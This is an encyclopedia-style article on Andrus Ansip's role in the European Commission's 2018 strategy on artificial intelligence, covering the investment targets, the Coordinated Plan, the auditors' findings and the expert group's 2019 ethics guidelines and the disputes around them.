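# Andrus Ansip and the European Union's 2018 strategy on artificial intelligence

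## Ansip's career and the road to a European AI strategy

Andrus Ansip is an Estonian politician who was a vice-president of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, when it published its first strategy on artificial intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. He led the Digital Single Market, the Commission's 2014–2019 programme to remove national barriers to online trade, services and data, and the strategy grew out of it. Three ideas in the strategy shaped what followed: the EU and its member states would coordinate their investment in AI, win public trust through ethics guidelines, and check whether their laws on safety and liability (the legal duty to compensate for harm) still fitted the technology. Ansip later sat in the European Parliament while it wrote the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets binding duties on AI according to risk.

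Before joining the European Commission, Ansip was prime minister of Estonia from April 2005 to March 2014. Estonia is a small state known for digital government, and the German government called it a trailblazer within Europe in *Advancing Europe with digitalisation*, its account of a 2017 summit. Ansip joined the Commission on 1 November 2014 and left at the start of July 2019 to take a seat in the European Parliament. According to Parliament's *Andrus ANSIP* page, he belonged to the liberal Renew Europe group from 2 July 2019 to 15 July 2024, and his committees included a special committee on AI.

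### Who decides in the Commission

The Commission has one member from each member state (28 in Ansip's time) and takes decisions as a body, the College, so no commissioner can adopt a strategy alone. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019, added a layer of coordination by putting vice-presidents in charge of projects that spanned several portfolios. In his letter of appointment to Ansip, *Mission letter*, Juncker (2014) asked him to "steer and coordinate" the work of other commissioners and named seven portfolios in particular, from justice to agriculture.

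This gave Ansip real power over the agenda. Juncker wrote that, as a general rule, he would put no new initiative before the College unless a vice-president had recommended it. Ansip had much less power over staff, because vice-presidents had the support of the Commission's central secretariat but could draw on other departments only in consultation with the commissioner each reported to. Blackman and Renda (2014), in *The New Juncker Commission*, a commentary for the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, described the result as a digital portfolio split in two, with Ansip steering and Günther Oettinger, the commissioner for the digital economy and society, preparing the legislative steps. They thought the new structure was a good start and that everything would depend on getting the member states to agree.

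The split disappeared for half a year after Oettinger moved to the budget portfolio at the beginning of 2017 and Juncker temporarily gave Ansip the digital economy portfolio, according to Agence Europe's *EPP MEP Mariya Gabriel is Bulgaria's proposal for commissioner*. Ansip kept it until 7 July 2017, when the member states' governments backed the appointment of Mariya Gabriel, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, according to a British minister in Hansard's *Thursday 20th July 2017* (2017).

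In his *Mission Letter* of 16 May 2017, Juncker (2017) told Gabriel to contribute to projects that Ansip steered and, as a rule, to liaise closely with him on other initiatives. But DG CONNECT, the Commission's main digital department, would report to her. Neither her letter nor Ansip's mentions artificial intelligence, so the division of work on AI has to be inferred from these general arrangements. On that reading, by April 2018 Ansip coordinated the work, Gabriel oversaw the department, and the College was responsible for the text. The phrase "Ansip's strategy" is therefore fair only as shorthand for his coordinating role.

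### Communications, directives and regulations

The 2018 strategy is a Communication, a policy paper that announces the Commission's aims and plans but is not legally binding. The Commission can adopt a Communication on its own authority. Binding law takes longer because the Commission only proposes it, and Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, must then agree on a text.

Such a law is usually either a directive or a regulation. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write it into its own law, which produces national variations and delays. For example, according to the European Commission's *Mid-Term Review on the implementation of the Digital Single Market Strategy* (2017), only 15 member states had reported by the end of February 2017 that they had fully written into national law a 2014 directive on cutting the cost of broadband networks. A regulation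 applies directly and in the same words in every member state, as the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on personal data, has done since May 2018.

Ansip's main complaint about digital Europe was that it had too many sets of national rules, and of the three instruments only a regulation replaces them with a single text. He also knew how slowly the EU passed laws. By May 2017, Parliament and the Council had adopted only one of the 35 proposals the Commission had put forward under the Digital Single Market.

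### From monitoring to a mandate, 2016–2017

Ansip wrote about the subject before the Commission had a plan for it. His November 2016 magazine article, *Beyond the 21st century* (Ansip, 2016), begins with the first industrial robot, installed in 1961, and goes on to machines that inspect power lines or sort nuclear waste. These are robots in the old sense, doing dull or dangerous work in place of people or alongside them.

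The Commission published its mid-term review of the Digital Single Market on 10 May 2017, while Ansip was both coordinating vice-president and acting commissioner. In a short passage on AI near the end of the chapter on digital transformation, the Commission quoted an estimate that the market for robots and AI would reach EUR 142 billion by 2020, declared that the EU should be "in a leading position", and promised to "continue to monitor" opportunities and challenges. It set out no strategy or deadline for AI. Elsewhere, it undertook to consider whether civil liability law needed changes for robotics, AI and 3D printing, and it listed AI last among eight technologies that were to share about EUR 3.2 billion of research funding.

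Agence Europe obtained an earlier draft in which the Commission planned to publish a strategic vision on AI by the end of 2017, according to its article *Commission reaffirms political vision for single digital market strategy*. The published passage on AI contains no such promise. Ansip then held both digital posts, but the two texts do not show who wrote the promise or who removed it. They do show that somebody in the Commission was thinking of an AI strategy months before national leaders asked for one, and that the College was not yet ready to commit itself.

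AI was not the priority that spring. The Commission's announcement of the review, which EU Reporter carried as *#EuropeanCommission calls for swift adoption of key proposals*, named online platforms, the data economy and cybersecurity as the areas for further action. A published summary of Ansip (2017), *Keynote speech by Vice-President Ansip in charge of the Digital Single Market*, given on 15 June, covers data flows, 5G networks, the internet of things and cybersecurity but does not mention AI. The 2018 strategy presented the May review as the starting point and quoted the ambition to lead, but left out the modest promise to monitor.

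Other bodies wanted faster action. Parliament had recommended civil law rules for robotics. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civic groups, had issued an opinion on AI on its own initiative. It asked for a European code of ethics, a European AI infrastructure, a review of whether existing laws were adequate, and support for innovation, above all for the common good. Much of the 2018 strategy resembles these requests.

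Estonia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council in the second half of 2017, brought the subject to national leaders. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas hosted them in Tallinn on 29 September for a summit on digital policy. Before the summit, EUobserver reported that it would produce no written declaration or conclusions. The Baltic Times' *Conclusions of Tallinn Digital Summit include creating a digital continent* (2017) reports that Ratas instead published his own conclusions a week after the meeting, having taken feedback. They are therefore the host's summary rather than a text the leaders negotiated.

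In the passages reprinted in *Tallinn Digital Summit* by CLEPA, the car-parts suppliers' association, Ratas discussed AI mostly as something that needs data. He wanted the EU to have the world's best framework for accessing and reusing data, "including for the development of artificial intelligence solutions", together with high standards of ethics and data protection. He also wanted industry to adopt AI faster. After the summit, he called for investment in AI and supercomputing but conceded to reporters that the states' visions of a digital Europe were still very different, according to ERR News' *Ratas after Digital Summit*.

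There is little evidence that Ansip shaped the summit's agenda, although it took place in his country and on his subject. He had left the Estonian government three and a half years earlier, and ERR News' report does not mention him. A year later, in *Prime Minister Ratas opening speech at Tallinn Digital Summit 2018*, Ratas (2018) spoke with Ansip in the audience of "a big step" towards a digital single market, in AI among other fields. The remark was a host's courtesy to a guest, and it concerned progress since the first summit, not how that summit's agenda was set.

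Three weeks after the Tallinn summit, the European Council, in which the heads of state or government set the EU's general direction, formally invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018, while ensuring a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The invitation was part of its conclusions of 19 October, which listed nine things that a digital Europe needed (European Council, 2017). It came under the eighth, "a sense of urgency to address emerging trends" such as AI and blockchain (the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies). The European Council also welcomed Ratas's conclusions as an excellent basis for further work.

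The national leaders made the request in half a sentence and did not say what such an approach should contain. Still, it turned AI from a topic for the Commission to monitor into a task with a deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), which tracks such requests, listed it in a table of commitments with the Commission as the responsible actor. Neither text names a commissioner, but Ansip was responsible for coordinating the Commission's digital initiatives.

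### Data and 28 sets of rules

On 9 March 2018 Ansip, Gabriel and Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, announced that the Commission would set up a group of experts on AI. Later that month Ansip outlined the coming strategy to EESC members. EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy* gives the fullest account of how he spoke about AI in the weeks before the strategy's publication.

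Ansip first told the members that market fragmentation was a major hurdle to the Digital Single Market and consequently to AI. Large global companies could deal with 28 different sets of national rules, but start-ups and other small firms found it "practically impossible". If nothing changed, Europe would in effect be telling its founders to "stay at home or go to the US if you want to scale up". He also said that Amazon, Google and Facebook held large parts of the European market, which let them collect huge quantities of data to teach their computers, while European start-ups had no access to data.

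The reasoning is that machine learning improves with data, and companies gather data by serving many customers. A European company that cannot afford to expand across borders will serve few. Common rules would let it grow and so gather more data.

Most of this was the established case for the Digital Single Market, extended to a new technology. Ansip was referring to rules on digital business in general, and in EU Reporter's account he mentions no national law on AI. He put the cost of fragmentation at up to EUR 415 billion a year, a figure from an analysis for the European Parliament that covers the whole digital market, not AI specifically. He used the same figure at an event that the think tank Friends of Europe summarised in *Europe's Digital Single Market and the 4th Industrial Revolution*, where he said that the single market "exists only in the physical world".

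The case that common rules would lead to more data is also weaker than the case that they would lead to growth. A single rulebook would spare a start-up the cost of complying with 27 other sets of national rules, but it would not bring in users, and the American platforms, which already had users, would benefit from simpler rules too. Harmonisation could therefore solve at best part of the problem that Ansip described, and the rest of the solution had to be access to data that others already held. The Commission seems to have recognised this, since alongside the 2018 strategy it proposed to make data sharing easier and to open up more public-sector and research data.

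The EESC's members pressed Ansip on employment. He was very optimistic, arguing that progress had always created more jobs than it destroyed. The members asked mainly about the period between the loss of old occupations and the appearance of new ones, which they insisted governments would have to manage. Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the committee's opinion on AI, still welcomed his outline as meeting the committee's call for Europe to lead in developing AI responsibly.

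### The declaration of 10 April 2018

The last step before the strategy was a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which representatives of 24 member states and Norway signed in Brussels on 10 April 2018. Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Romania did not sign at first. By December all member states had signed it, according to an annex to the Coordinated Plan, which was the joint plan of the European Commission and the member states for carrying out the strategy.

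The signatories agreed to cooperate in three areas: Europe's industrial capacity in AI, including better access to public-sector data; the consequences of AI for jobs and education; and an adequate legal and ethical framework. Two weeks later, the Commission organised the aims of its strategy under nearly the same headings. The states' commitments were light. They would "consider" giving AI priority in research funding, "exchange views" on ethical and legal frameworks, and "contribute" to a network of centres that help firms adopt digital technology. They named no sum of money and set no deadline, but they agreed to review progress regularly.

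Ministers, state secretaries and diplomats signed the declaration for their governments, and Siim Sikkut, the government's chief information officer, signed for Estonia. Ansip's name is not on it, but he spoke in Brussels the same day and was blunter about money than the declaration. According to Central Banking's *Investment key to Europe's digital future, says Commission's Ansip*, he said that Europe would have no digital future without adequate investment in technologies such as AI and blockchain, and that there was "quite some ground to catch up".

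## Investment and coordination: the April 2018 strategy and the December plan

In the strategy, the European Commission defined AI as systems that display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions, "with some degree ...", to achieve specific goals. Such a system could be software alone, like a search engine or a voice assistant, or part of a machine such as a drone or a car. Because the definition relies on the term "intelligent behaviour", it gives no test for borderline cases, and the Commission's own examples include spam filters. This does little harm in a policy paper, but it matters more when someone has to decide which spending counts as investment in AI.

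The Commission judged that Europe was strong in AI research but invested too little. Of the 100 institutions with the most-cited AI research, 32 were European, 30 American and 15 Chinese. But private investment in AI in 2016 was only €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, according to figures the Commission took from the consultancy McKinsey. Companies were also slow to adopt digital tools. In 2017 only a tenth of small and medium-sized firms analysed big data.

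On the day of publication, Ansip also said that the EU needed to catch up, citing the upper ends of these ranges, according to the Associated Press' *EU wants 28 nation bloc to invest $24B in AI by 2020* (2018). Europe trailed badly at either end, but the gap was in private investment, over which the Commission has little direct influence.

The strategy has three parts: investment and wider use of AI, preparation for changes in work, and an ethical and legal framework.

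### Where the €20 billion was to come from

The Commission estimated that public and private investment in AI research and development across the EU was €4–5 billion in 2017. It wanted the EU as a whole to increase this investment to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and then to more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's calculations show that the first target was a total for 2018 to 2020, or about €7 billion a year, although its wording suggests an annual figure.

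| Source of the money, 2018–2020 | Amount | Share of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | €1.5 billion | 7.5% |
| Existing public-private partnerships, for example in robotics and big data | €2.5 billion | 12.5% |
| Member states and all other companies (the remainder) | €16 billion | 80% |

The Commission's €1.5 billion came from the existing budget of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020. It averaged €500 million a year, about 70% more than before, so the increase was roughly €0.6 billion over the three years. If spending across the EU had stayed at its 2017 level, it would have totalled €12–15 billion over the same period. The target therefore required an extra €5–8 billion, nearly all of it from outside the Commission.

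The Commission acknowledged this dependence in the strategy, saying the total would pass €20 billion "if" member states and the private sector made similar efforts. It could not make them do so, because governments set their own budgets and companies choose their own investments. According to *Ambiția UE în ceea ce privește inteligența artificială* (2024), the European Court of Auditors' special report on the EU's AI effort, the treaties let the EU coordinate or support what its members do on industry, research and digital skills. The yearly target was harder still, since it meant almost tripling the €7 billion. The Commission later committed to providing €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027, or 5% of the yearly target.

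The Commission planned to spend its own share on research centres, testing sites and an "AI-on-demand platform", where firms could find algorithms, data and computing power in one place. It also relied on more than 400 existing regional advice centres, called Digital Innovation Hubs. In the Commission's example, a small maker of metal car parts asks its hub how AI could improve production. Experts visit the factory, propose a change and carry it out, and the EU pays part of the cost.

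### Work and skills

The Commission was more guarded about employment than Ansip had been with the EESC, saying that "jobs will be created, others will disappear, most will be transformed". It admitted that nobody could yet reliably quantify the effect. It also warned that AI might hit lower-skilled jobs harder, whereas earlier digital technology had mainly automated middle-skilled work.

The Commission wanted to give all Europeans basic digital skills, help workers whose jobs were likely to change or disappear, and increase the number of AI specialists. Europe then had at least 350,000 vacancies for computing professionals. For 2018 the Commission promised retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, traineeships in advanced digital skills, and an expert report on AI and the labour market. It also proposed widening the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps workers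 who lose their jobs when production moves abroad, to cover redundancies caused by automation.

This partly addressed the EESC members' concern about the transition. But labour and education policy are the responsibility of the member states. The €27 billion for skills of all kinds from the EU's structural funds, the largest sum in this part of the strategy, was already in the 2014–2020 budget. The Commission set no numerical target for retraining in AI. The auditors left skills out of their study because the EU's measures were narrower than the national ones, so this part of the strategy has not had a comparable assessment.

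### The Coordinated Plan

The strategy had promised a Coordinated Plan by the end of 2018, and it followed in December. The plan kept both €20 billion targets and the Commission's €1.5 billion, as the trade journalist James Blackman (2018) reported in *Europe reveals four-step AI plan, €20 billion AI funding target*. The auditors counted 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states, and found that the Commission's were generally more detailed.

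The states' first task was to adopt national AI strategies by June 2019. Other measures concerned skills and shared resources. A support centre would offer companies model contracts and good practice for sharing data. The plan also envisaged €1.5 billion from the EU budget for sites where firms could test AI products in realistic conditions. The Commission and a group of national officials would review progress every year.

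The plan placed no obligations on member states. It relied on the "open method of coordination", under which governments agree on common aims and compare their progress, with no penalty for those that fall behind. It also did not divide the €20 billion among them, so no government could know its fair share or be criticised for missing it.

Only ten states had published a strategy by the deadline, and five of those had done so before the plan existed. Ansip's country, Estonia, was not among the ten. He left the Commission days after the deadline. By mid-2023, four states (Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania) still had no strategy. In its published reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) counted the other 23 as evidence that the plan had succeeded, though late. The auditors agreed that the plans had been essential in prompting governments to write strategies. But of the 20 national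 authorities that answered the auditors' survey, only nine had set multi-year goals for public spending on AI.

The Commission revised the plan in 2021. It named seven priority sectors, including health, agriculture and robotics, and aimed to invest €7 billion of EU money in AI between 2021 and 2027. It kept the €20 billion targets.

The shared facilities came slowly. By the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €110.8 million to four testing sites, about 7% of the €1.5 billion foreseen in 2018. The data-sharing centre consisted of an inactive blog, with a replacement website under construction. The Commission answered that such an ecosystem "is not happening overnight" and that its facilities were fully operational as of March 2024. Such facilities may take that long to build, but the delay meant that small firms had little use of them in the five years after the plan.

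The loose definition of AI also caused problems for a pilot scheme that the Commission and the European Investment Fund launched in 2020 to finance young AI and blockchain companies, with a guarantee of €100 million. The guidelines for fund managers did not clearly define an AI activity. The auditors examined 20 of the companies that received money and found that 60% had not demonstrated any radical innovation in AI and that about half were based outside the EU.

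### Did Europe reach the targets?

The Commission nearly met its own spending target for 2018–2020. The auditors found that it had provided €1.4 billion in AI research grants, compared with the €1.5 billion planned, though €0.2 billion of the grants went to countries outside the EU.

For 2021 and 2022, the auditors counted €1.4 billion, €0.6 billion short of the target, while the Commission reported more than €3 billion. The auditors blamed the shortfall on the late start of new EU programmes. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from how they were counted. The auditors searched the titles of funded projects for terms such as "machine learning", which misses projects that use AI without naming it in the title. The Commission tagged the use of AI in every part of its research programme and counted money made available in calls for proposals, which can include projects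 where AI plays a minor role. The true figure may well lie between the two.

The €2.5 billion from partnerships is harder to check. The robotics and big data partnerships reported that they had met their goals for private investment, but those goals covered a longer period, and the industry associations' estimates came from an anonymised survey whose reliability the auditors could not establish. The EU paid 74% of the cost of AI projects in Horizon 2020, compared with 78% across the whole programme, which suggests that public money drew in at most slightly more private money for AI than for other fields.

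Whether Europe reached the €20 billion depends on what counts as investment in AI. The auditors concluded that it had exceeded the target, based on a study by Commission staff. *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the 27 remaining member states invested €12.7–16 billion in 2020 alone, and its growth rates imply about €31–37 billion over the three years. To get their estimate, Evas and her colleagues took economy-wide spending on R&D, skills, software, data and intangible assets such as design, and multiplied each by a coefficient for the part attributable to AI.

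But the Commission had set the target as an increase over a baseline that counted only R&D. R&D made up 30% of the 2020 total, or about €4.8 billion at the upper estimate, roughly the Commission's figure for 2017. If the proportion was similar in 2018 and 2019, R&D came to some €11 billion over the three years, little more than half the target. These figures do not prove that R&D spending stood still, because the baseline included the United Kingdom and was itself a rough estimate. The Commission had calculated that AI accounted for about 13% of its own research budget for information technology and assumed a similar share for governments and companies.

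Small changes in method greatly alter the investment estimates. An earlier edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch*, put the 2019 figure at €7.9–9 billion, while the later study implies €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year. The auditors found that the Commission had neither justified the target with a documented assessment nor specified how to measure it. Europe comfortably met the target under the broad definition but probably missed it under the narrow one.

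The comparison with the United States is less ambiguous and more relevant to Ansip's argument about catching up. In the spending categories with comparable data, the auditors put the American lead at €4.8 billion in 2018 and €10.7 billion in 2020, so Europe fell further behind even as its investment grew. The effort failed to meet the Commission's goal of investment in line with the EU's economic weight and with spending on other continents.

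Evas and colleagues estimated that investment in 2020 was 63–80% of the target of more than €20 billion a year, and projected that it would exceed €30 billion by 2025 if growth continued. The estimates came from the European Commission's *AI Watch*, a monitoring service that ran only from 2018 to 2022. The auditors found that the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023, so it could not check the projection.

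### New targets after 2024

In its English summary, the European Court of Auditors called the investment targets "too vague and outdated". The Commission largely accepted this, writing that generative AI had caused such a surge in investment that the 2018 target "can no longer serve as a benchmark". It agreed to work out a new target using OECD data.

The Commission refused, however, to agree on targets for each member state. It argued that national targets would lead governments to duplicate one another's work in fashionable areas and neglect others, whereas pooled money could buy things no single state could afford. This is a good argument for buying supercomputers together, but a weaker one against telling each government what it should contribute, which the EU already does for its climate goals, as the auditors pointed out. Without national figures, a new European total would have the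 same weakness as the old one.

According to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants “more investment” in AI*, the member states largely endorsed the auditors' recommendations when their ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024* (2024).

By then the Commission had turned to computing power. In January 2024 it presented a package worth about €4 billion up to 2027. More than half, €2.1 billion from the EU and the member states, was for "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with services for companies that build AI. Another €100 million was meant to attract €1 billion of further investment in start-ups.

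In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, ten times the 2018 target of €20 billion. The Commission included it in its AI Continent Action Plan that April. As with the 2018 target, most of the money would have to come from private investors.

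## Trust through ethics: the expert group, the AI Alliance and the 2019 guidelines

The 2018 strategy's second idea was that people and firms would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that ethics guidelines could help earn that trust. Guidelines could also be ready sooner than a law. The Commission gave its experts nine months to write them.

### Trust as a condition for using AI

Ansip argued for trust on practical grounds. In the European Commission's *Artificial intelligence* (2018), the 9 March press release announcing the search for experts, he said that developing AI took data, supercomputers and bold investment, while its take-up also depended on public debate and respect for ethical principles. "As always with the use of technologies, trust is a must," he added. In a December statement that appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Have your say*, he said that before people would accept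 AI, they had to "know that their privacy is respected, that decisions are not biased".

When the guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, Ansip said that ethics was "not a luxury feature or an add-on". He called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" that could give Europe a competitive advantage, according to IMI's *European Commission takes forward its work on ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence*, a Ukrainian reprint of the press release. Staff usually draft such quotations, so they are better evidence of his public position than of his reasoning. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Communication that the College adopted that day, also uses the phrase "win-win proposition".

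In that text the Commission explained that algorithms may rely on incomplete data, attackers may tamper with them, and their decisions may be biased or wrong. If Europe applied the technology without considering these problems, it would harm people and make them reluctant to use AI. European companies already had a reputation for safe, high-quality products, and the Commission hoped they could build on it to create a brand of trustworthy AI.

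This argument works best where good conduct helps sales. A hospital is unlikely to buy a diagnostic system that its doctors distrust. The argument is weaker where ethical conduct costs money, or where the people affected are not the customers. A job applicant, for example, does not choose the software that ranks applications. Also, unless somebody checks, the public cannot tell a company that follows voluntary guidelines from one that only says it does.

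Giovanni Buttarelli, the EU's data protection supervisor, wanted both guidelines and law. In *Keynote speech on privacy, data protection and cyber security* (2018), given the day before the strategy came out, he accepted a role for self-regulation but called binding rules indispensable. He thought regulation rarely stifles innovation and instead changes companies' incentives.

### The 52 experts

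The Commission gave people a month to apply to join the expert group, and nearly 500 did. It chose 52 and announced the appointments on 14 June (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group's main task was to draft guidelines by the end of 2018, based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an existing advisory body.

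In that notice, Gabriel commented on the appointments. Her department, DG CONNECT, was in charge of the group, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the official register entry. Neither document mentions Ansip having a role in choosing the members.

Industry had half the seats in the expert group. In *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations. They found only four experts in ethics and ten organisations concerned with consumer protection and civil rights. That leaves about a dozen members, presumably academics in fields such as computer science and law.

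Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the expert group, said that industry dominated it too much. The software company SAP in effect had three representatives: its AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Yet the group had no academic expert on data protection.

Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, later defended its composition in a personal capacity in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She wrote that the members came from 28 countries and that 44% were women. She argued that companies belonged in the group because they would have to put the guidelines into practice. The rules of procedure also called for consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the rest. But a consensus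 rule still lets a bloc keep sentences out of the text, and industry, with half the seats, was well placed to do so.

The experts met nine times between June 2018 and March 2019. Smuha considered the deadline very short for so large a group, which also had to write a second report, on policy and investment, by the summer.

### The AI Alliance and the December draft

The AI Alliance opened on the day of the appointments as an online forum that anyone could join. It had more than 2,700 members by April 2019 and more than 3,500 a few months later. Members could debate with the experts, share documents and comment on drafts, and the Commission promised that their views would inform the group's recommendations. They had no vote on the text, and the expert group, which steered the Alliance, decided which suggestions to adopt.

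The group published its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018. The Commission first asked for comments by 18 January but seems to have extended the deadline, since Smuha reports that the consultation lasted six weeks. More than 500 comments came in from members of the Alliance and others, and the group also heard from national officials.

The group revised the draft in response to the comments. Many readers had complained that it confused ethics with law, and some suspected an attempt to replace one with the other. The group set up a small legal task force, which separated the legal duties in the text from the ethical ones. It also added a section on conflicts between principles. It dropped the slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" because the guidelines ought to apply to any AI used in Europe, wherever it came from. Readers disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative and others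 too optimistic.

### What the group wrote and what the Commission decided

The expert group wrote the Ethics Guidelines of 8 April 2019, and the Commission adopted its own Communication on them the same day. In it, the Commission welcomed the guidelines as "valuable input for its policy-making", supported their seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. It also stated that the guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations.

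The Commission responded to the guidelines with a Communication. Smuha points out that it has about 700 expert groups and seldom responds to their reports this way. Ansip shared responsibility for that decision with the other commissioners and praised the guidelines in public, but he did not write them.

The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and considered all three necessary. Robustness had to be both technical and social, since a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

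The group then drew four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and why it reaches its decisions. The experts also argued over beneficence, the principle of doing good, but left it off the final list.

The group derived seven requirements from the four principles. Smuha lists the elements of each, and a company that uses AI to rank job applicants could apply them roughly as follows.

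| Requirement | Main elements | In a hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed choice, human oversight | Recruiters can question and overrule the ranking |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reproducible results | The same application always gets the same score, and recruiters can take over if the system fails |
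| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, good data, controlled access | The company does not use the data to guess at an applicant's religion or sexual orientation |
| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, clear communication | Applicants know that AI ranks them and can ask why they scored as they did |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, accessibility, a say for those affected | The company checks whether past hiring decisions have biased the system |
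| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, effects on society and democracy | The company considers the system's energy use and its effect on access to work |
| Accountability | Audits, reports of harm, documented trade-offs, redress | Auditors can inspect the system, and applicants can challenge a wrongful rejection |

Finally, an assessment list turned the requirements into questions that developers and users could ask about their own systems, with no outside body having to approve the answers. The experts had wanted to try the list on real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so they proposed a pilot phase, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The group presented a final version in July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

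A company that worked through the list would learn a good deal about its hiring system but would still have hard choices to make. Suppose 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants hold a degree the job requires. A system that shortlists everyone with the degree treats equally qualified people alike but picks men twice as often as women. If the company instead shortlists men and women at the same rate, it must either pass over some qualified men or include some unqualified women. The guidelines tell the company to avoid unfair bias but do not say which of these approaches is unfair.

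The company may also find that an explainable ranking system is less accurate than an opaque one. Under the guidelines, it should weigh such trade-offs methodically and document them. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, it should not use the system in that form. But the company decides whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and the guidelines carry no penalty for deciding wrongly.

How strictly the requirements apply depends on what is at stake. The European Commission compared a system that recommends an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and thought the first needed less supervision. Hiring systems fall somewhere between the two, and under the guidelines a company using one must work out where.

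### "Ethics washing" and the missing red lines

The sharpest criticism came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of its few ethicists. He accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant taking part in debates on ethics to postpone or prevent legislation. He thought politicians sometimes did the same. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". But he also called them the best in the world on the subject.

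Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from only one side.

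The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It discusses several of the same uses, including covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, but as "critical concerns". Metzinger (2019) noted in his slides, *AI at the service of society*, that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry strongly dominated the guidelines. The slides are dated 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's final meeting before adoption. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

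The guidelines do say that a system should not go ahead where no acceptable trade-off exists, and that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. So the group accepted that some things are off limits, but it dropped the list of cases. That list would have mattered most in practice, because a company can easily agree that dignity is absolute while denying that its own product violates it.

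Smuha rejected the charge of ethics washing. She argued that many binding EU laws already applied to AI, that the Commission was speeding up its review of several of them, and that nobody had announced a moratorium on new ones. She also thought it made little sense to blame the experts for writing non-binding guidelines when the Commission had asked for them. All 52 members signed the text, she noted, although each had the right to refuse and write a dissenting opinion. According to its first page, however, members do not necessarily support every statement in the text, and Metzinger described the result as a compromise he was not proud of.

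Smuha's best evidence that the experts were not trying to keep legislation away is their next document, the policy recommendations of June 2019. In it, they asked the Commission to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and, for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, to consider mandatory traceability, audits and checks before use.

Some evidence suggests that the guidelines delayed legislation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. When the guidelines came out, the Commission gave itself a year to see whether companies followed the principles or regulation was necessary, according to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. But the Commission's term was due to end that autumn, and it could hardly have passed a major new law by then. The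 guidelines may have delayed a law by some months, but they did not prevent one. In 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

Metzinger also objected to the term "trustworthy AI", which he called "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that robust AI would make the unethical conduct of bad actors more effective. The group had added a paragraph to the final text explaining that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine. This addresses his objection to the wording but not his worry about bad actors, who are the least likely to follow voluntary guidelines.

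After the dispute, the EU's legislators listed all seven of the guidelines' requirements in recital 27 of the AI Act, as non-binding principles to be used in designing AI and drafting voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties, so the requirements remained voluntary in that form, although the Act's articles made several of the same ideas binding.

### Long-term risks

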